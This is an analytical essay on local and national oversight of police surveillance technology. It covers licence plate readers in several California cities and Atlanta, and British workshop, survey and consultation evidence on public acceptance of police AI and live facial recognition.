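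### Where a board's influence comes from

Councils can refuse a tool much more easily before the police have bought it. In Vista, a city north of San Diego, the sheriff's station asked for 12 to 18 license plate readers. According to The Coast News' *Vista council rejects license plate readers, requests more data*, the council unanimously refused because the sheriff's officers had no figures on how well the readers worked in other cities, and some members doubted the safeguards against illegal data sharing. The council didn't have to cancel a contract or take away a tool detectives relied on. San Diego's privacy board raised similar objections at the same early stage, but it could not make anyone answer them.

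Budgets give councils less control than it seems. San Diego's council could have cut the readers from any budget, but members had to find a majority while also arguing about other spending, such as libraries. A council also can't use its budget to control a free trial. The Nova pilot was free for the first year and would then have cost $230,000 a year, by which time officers might have come to depend on it.

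Councils and boards probably neglect their access to the logs more than any other power. Journalists, not the boards or councils, made the Nova contract and the search for the domestic violence victim public. In Mountain View, California, the Mountain View Voice (2026) likewise found that more than 250 California agencies had searched the city's plate data without its permission. The police chief turned off all 30 cameras, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract.

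Councils can't count on having a local newspaper with the time and money for such work. A proposal in Atlanta would require police to audit their use of surveillance technology every month and report violations directly to the council, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Atlanta City Council Weighs Surveillance Oversight Ordinance with ACLU-Backed Review Panel* (2026). An audit there in September had flagged 79 police searches. Monthly reports would be an improvement, but the police would still be checking themselves. An outside auditor who could check random searches from the log would be more likely to notice a use that the department considered normal.

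A board also needs someone who understands the software. Atlanta's proposed review panel would include councillors, community representatives and a technical expert chosen by the ACLU of Georgia. The police may distrust an expert chosen by a group that campaigns against some of their tools, so a neutral appointment would make the findings harder to dismiss. In San Diego, volunteers were able to ask about AI capabilities and data sharing even though they had not been told which plate reader they were reviewing. Missing information was a bigger problem for them than a lack of expertise, which suggests that a board should be able to stop the process until the police answer its questions.

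A council's other powers are more effective when it can also withdraw permission for a tool, because a police department that could lose the tool has a strong reason to answer the council's questions. But in San Diego this power was of little use until a scandal made a large majority willing to use it. A council could instead make smaller penalties automatic. For example, if the police failed to report a new type of use, that could trigger a 60-day suspension while the council investigated.

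### Whether approval gives the police cover

Critics suspect that oversight mostly lets the police do what they already wanted to do, with a council's approval. Some evidence from San Diego supports this. In December 2025 the council approved all 54 policies it voted on. In early 2024, Gloria had cited transparency and accountability as reasons to trust the cameras, though the privacy board had advised against them (City of San Diego, 2024). Shortly before the final vote in 2026, Wahl still cited the board's oversight as a safeguard.

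The count of approvals is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the 54 policies covered tools that hardly anyone opposed, such as robots for armed response teams. Police may also drop proposals they expect to lose, and the figures omit anything dropped before a vote. The same count could come from a council that approved everything or from one whose police had learned what it would not accept. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record how each proposal changed before the vote, which tools the police withdrew and whether officers followed the final terms.

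San Jose's council unanimously cut the storage of licence plate data from a year to 30 days, banned plate readers from recording vehicles at places of worship and reproductive health clinics, and restricted federal access. The police had proposed these limits themselves, which makes the vote hard to interpret. A sceptic could say that the police chose restrictions they could accept and kept 474 cameras. But nearby cities had already abandoned their readers, so the police had good reason to offer concessions before the council demanded more. Drivers benefit from the shorter storage period either way.

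San Diego's reversal is the best evidence against the critics, because a council that existed only to approve police requests would not have taken away a tool the police valued. But the reversal took nearly three years, and both permissions the council withdrew were for the same streetlights. Cancellations are also less common nationally than the headlines suggest. Flock told KQED that its new city partnerships in 2026 outnumbered non-renewals by about seven to one. That is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the new cities' councils examined the contract before anyone signed it.

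## What members of the public accept, and on what conditions

San Diego's council turned against its licence plate readers partly because residents had become afraid of them. Governments and police forces also appeal to public opinion when they want to keep or expand such tools. British researchers have studied that opinion mainly through surveys, which collect quick answers from a large sample, and deliberation, in which a much smaller group learns about a tool, discusses it and explains its conclusions.

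### A workshop on 13 uses of AI

Jorgensen and colleagues held a one-day workshop for 15 people from the police, 11 community representatives who worked on racial bias, and four academics. The organisers split them into six mixed groups, which they reshuffled after lunch. Participants read a plain-language sheet on each of 13 uses of AI, with a real example, its aims and its known risks.

The groups then rated the uses green, amber or red. Green meant the police could go ahead with minimal checks, amber meant they needed a specific context and rigorous checks, and red meant they should not use the tool at all. The groups filled in 76 worksheets with their reasons, but some sheets had no rating. The table shows eight of the 13 uses.

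| Use | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sorting and summarising incident reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
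| Answering the public's questions with a chatbot | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The paper overstates the agreement among participants when it says they rejected three uses "outright". These are the first three in the table, whose average rating was worse than amber. Every group that rated reoffending prediction chose red, but two groups would have allowed advice on investigations under strict conditions, and three would have allowed victim prediction.

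Advice on whether to continue an investigation mainly affects victims, whereas most arguments for keeping decisions human concern suspects. If software advises the police to drop a burglary case, no one is wrongly jailed, but the householder may never find out why the police gave up. Some participants thought deciding whether to continue an investigation was the "bare minimum of what policing should be doing". The groups that chose amber wanted the software's advice to be one of several things an officer considered.

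### Objections to the idea and to its implementation

Participants objected in principle to predicting who will reoffend. They thought bias was "baked into" the scores and doubted that a score would prevent any crime. Some suggested that the police should instead ask what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job.

Hotspot maps got a better reception, even though they can also rely on biased arrest records. Participants liked the idea of planning where to send officers but objected to how police do it. They feared that more patrols would lead to more arrests, which would then lead to more patrols, and they didn't consider more arrests a worthwhile goal in itself.

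There is a practical reason to accept a map of violence but reject a reoffending score that has the same flaw. The map can also draw on hospital and ambulance records, which don't depend on whom the police choose to arrest. A reoffending score has to be based on records of who reoffended, and the authorities know about most offenders only because someone caught them.

Predicting who will become a victim is difficult in its own way because police protection can distort the data. If the police protect a woman from a dangerous former partner so well that he never attacks, her case will look low-risk unless the data record what they did. A system that learns from many such cases could underestimate the danger to the next woman. Better records would help, but nobody could know for certain which attacks the police had prevented.

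Participants consistently preferred tools that gave officers more information to tools that might in effect decide for them. They were also sceptical about human checks, and complained when discussing recruitment software that people propose a human in the loop without explaining how it would work. On transcripts, one worksheet response read "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" This matters for any force that promises both careful review and large savings, because checking every line of a transcript against the recording may leave little time saved, and a lighter check may miss a mistake that changes what a witness said.

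### The conditions for live facial recognition

All three groups that assessed live facial recognition rated it amber. They wanted the police to use it only for crimes that cause serious harm, and not for offences such as cannabis use. They also wanted the police to consult the community and to say who was on the watchlist, where the cameras were and what the alerts led to. They were concerned about bias in the choice of locations and of people to list, as well as in the software.

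The Metropolitan Police's policy doesn't meet the first of these conditions, because it lets officers list anyone wanted by the courts. The conditional support found at the workshop is therefore for a narrower system than the one in London. The workshop also took place before the public learned of the Essex Police pause.

The sample limits what the ratings can show. Half of the participants worked for the police, and most of the community representatives came through networks connected with the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme to reduce racial disparities. No one in the sample thought it was wrong to cooperate with the police at all, and one participant noted that young people were missing. Because each group gave a joint rating, the figures don't show whether officers and community representatives disagreed. Some community representatives needed encouragement to speak about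 AI, while police officers who knew no more about it did not.

The police presence probably does not fully explain the favourable ratings, however. Jorgensen and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which 40 police practitioners in Scotland were wary of both risk scores and facial recognition, and they found the mixed workshop more accepting than the police had been on their own.

They also warn that a force or supplier would be misusing their work by citing it as support for a technology or as proof that it had consulted communities. The ratings may not apply abroad, since a mistaken stop is more dangerous where officers routinely carry guns.

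### What a national survey found

The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports a much more representative survey. Researchers drew a random sample of people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, and 3,920 of them answered online in January 2025. Of these, 64% supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it.

The survey then asked about particular uses, and the results depend on how one counts the answers. For live facial recognition to find suspects, 24% said it was always acceptable, 35% usually and 29% sometimes. These add up to the headline figure of 88% acceptance, but someone who answered "sometimes" might reject most of a force's deployments.

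| Use | Always acceptable | At least sometimes acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective search for a suspect | 36% | 97% |
| Live search for a vulnerable person | 31% | 91% |
| Live search for a suspect | 24% | 88% |
| Identity check with an officer's phone | 17% | 84% |

People were more willing to accept the cameras for serious crimes. Even among the 306 respondents who had said live searches for suspects were never acceptable, 54% would allow them for murder. A majority of the full sample would also allow the cameras for fraud and antisocial behaviour, though the workshop's condition about serious harm would probably exclude both.

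Acceptance also varied by location. Most respondents accepted live facial recognition at airports (81%), protests (64%) and on high streets or in shopping centres (61%). Only 38% accepted it at schools or around places of worship, and 37% on residential streets. These differences are useful to anyone writing rules on locations, because a force that cited the overall figure of 64% to justify cameras on a housing estate would be ignoring the same respondents' lower support for using them on residential streets.

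Retrospective searches were the most popular use, although they have led to the wrongful arrests of people such as Alvi Choudhury. The survey described such a search without mentioning errors or the need for other evidence. It also took place before the public knew about the bias in the national database, and only 20% of respondents chose bias as a concern. More might have chosen it if they had known, so their answers are only weak evidence that the public accepts a biased system.

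### Trust in the police

Support for facial recognition was 81% among those who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who didn't trust them at all. Even in the second group, only 39% opposed it.

Researchers at the University of Reading found that 89% of people supported the technology's use in criminal investigations in 2026, almost the same as in 2020, while the share who trusted the police to use it responsibly fell from 63% to about 55%. So quite a few people seem to want the police to have the technology without trusting them to use it well, and they might naturally want someone else to set the limits.

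The Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019) also found that support was conditional, with a majority in favour where there was a clear public benefit and suitable safeguards. Research for the ICO found that concern about the police relying too much on the technology was one of the strongest predictors of discomfort. People with this concern may not trust a promise that an officer will always check its results.

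### Who is less willing to accept it

In the Home Office survey, people who were White, heterosexual or aged 55 and over were more likely than others to support police use. Black respondents, men, people under 35, graduates and people who identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual were more likely to oppose it, though this doesn't mean that most people in these groups did.

Black respondents were also more likely than others to have heard a lot or a fair amount about police facial recognition, so their opposition probably doesn't come from knowing less about it. The Home Office invited extra people from ethnic minorities, but the sample still had only 207 Black respondents. A percentage based on 207 people has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the survey can show a large difference between groups but gives only a rough picture of opinion within one.

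Asked what they would do if they knew the police were using the cameras in a public area, 4% said they would avoid the area completely and 17% said they would consider staying away or spending less time there. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to give these answers. If they did stay away or spend less time there, they would lose some of their freedom to use a town centre even if the cameras never made a mistake, so a count of false alerts would not include that loss.

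Acceptance also depended on how much crime an area had. Using live facial recognition in high-crime areas was always or usually acceptable to 79% of respondents, compared with 36% for low-crime areas. People may sensibly think cameras belong where they are most useful. Some may also approve of cameras more readily if they don't expect to walk past them. To distinguish these explanations, the Home Office would need to compare the answers of people who live in high-crime areas with those of everyone else.

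### Two readings of one consultation

The government also ran an open consultation on its planned law. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, the consultation received 13,845 submissions, and a consistent theme was that the police should use these technologies only in exceptional cases.

The Home Office concluded that there was strong support for facial recognition and a need for stronger safeguards, while Big Brother Watch concluded that the public was "raising the alarm". Neither can establish what the public as a whole thinks from these consultation responses, because people who respond tend to have strong views and campaign groups encourage their supporters to take part. A consultation is better at finding arguments that officials have missed, which can be good even if only one person makes them.

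StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search, objected because the government was already planning to add 40 camera vans to the existing ten while the consultation was still open. The government could reply that it had asked how to regulate the technology, not whether to use it. But a respondent who wanted fewer cameras could reasonably wonder whether their answer would make any difference.

### Who should sit on the oversight body

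The Home Office also commissioned a public dialogue, which its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) describes as targeted engagement with under-represented groups. Biometric Update reports that participants worried about racial profiling, but also about police who don't respond when people need them. They asked for regular audits, training in handling misidentifications, a formal standard to prevent bias and penalties for deliberate misuse.

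They wanted the oversight body to include members of the public, academics, and someone from either the Home Office or the police. This combines models that people usually present as alternatives. A police member could explain why a higher match threshold would give the force fewer leads, and the other members could ask to see the records. But the body would be less independent if the police member could also vote on whether to penalise a force, so it might be better to let that member join the discussion but not vote.

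Scottish focus groups put more weight on an oversight body's powers than on its membership. The Scottish Police Authority's *Appendix B National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition Focus Groups Key Findings* records a suggestion that an independent body should report every year on the use of the cameras, focusing on human rights, and have powers to act on any concerns it raised. Participants also wanted trials to check for bias and an accessible way to seek redress.

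### What public support can justify

A majority in a survey can hide strong opposition among the people most affected. Suppose 10% of a city's residents live where the police want to put cameras. If 80% of them oppose the cameras and 70% of other residents support them, a survey of the whole city will find 65% support, which is close to the Home Office's national figure.

A council should ask those residents separately before it votes, because doing so would expose the problem. Their answers still wouldn't settle whether the burden was fair. Even if most of them were tired of being robbed and welcomed the cameras, a man whom the software kept mistaking for a robber would have the same complaint, because his neighbours can't give up his rights for him.

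Deliberation is better at bringing out complaints like his, because participants have to give reasons and hear replies. Few deliberative exercises on police AI have included the communities it affects. Jorgensen and colleagues cite the Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council, which discussed facial recognition, and a study of crime-mapping software in which community members questioned the tool's purpose more often than experts did. The *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication* describes another exercise, in which 58 members of the public heard from specialists and said that one possible strength of AI was reducing human error.

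The workshop's participants already worked on policing or racial bias, so they may have held their stricter views before they arrived. The contrast with the survey's broad approval is therefore weak evidence that people become more cautious as they learn more. A citizens' jury could test this by asking residents chosen by lottery for their opinions before and after they question police officers and people who had been wrongly stopped. But a jury of 20 or 30 people would be too small to measure public opinion precisely, and its members would have no mandate from anyone else.

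For these reasons, a jury should advise an elected body and not replace it. Its advice would be harder to ignore if the law required the police to answer each recommendation in public before the council voted, and if the police could not buy the cameras before that vote.
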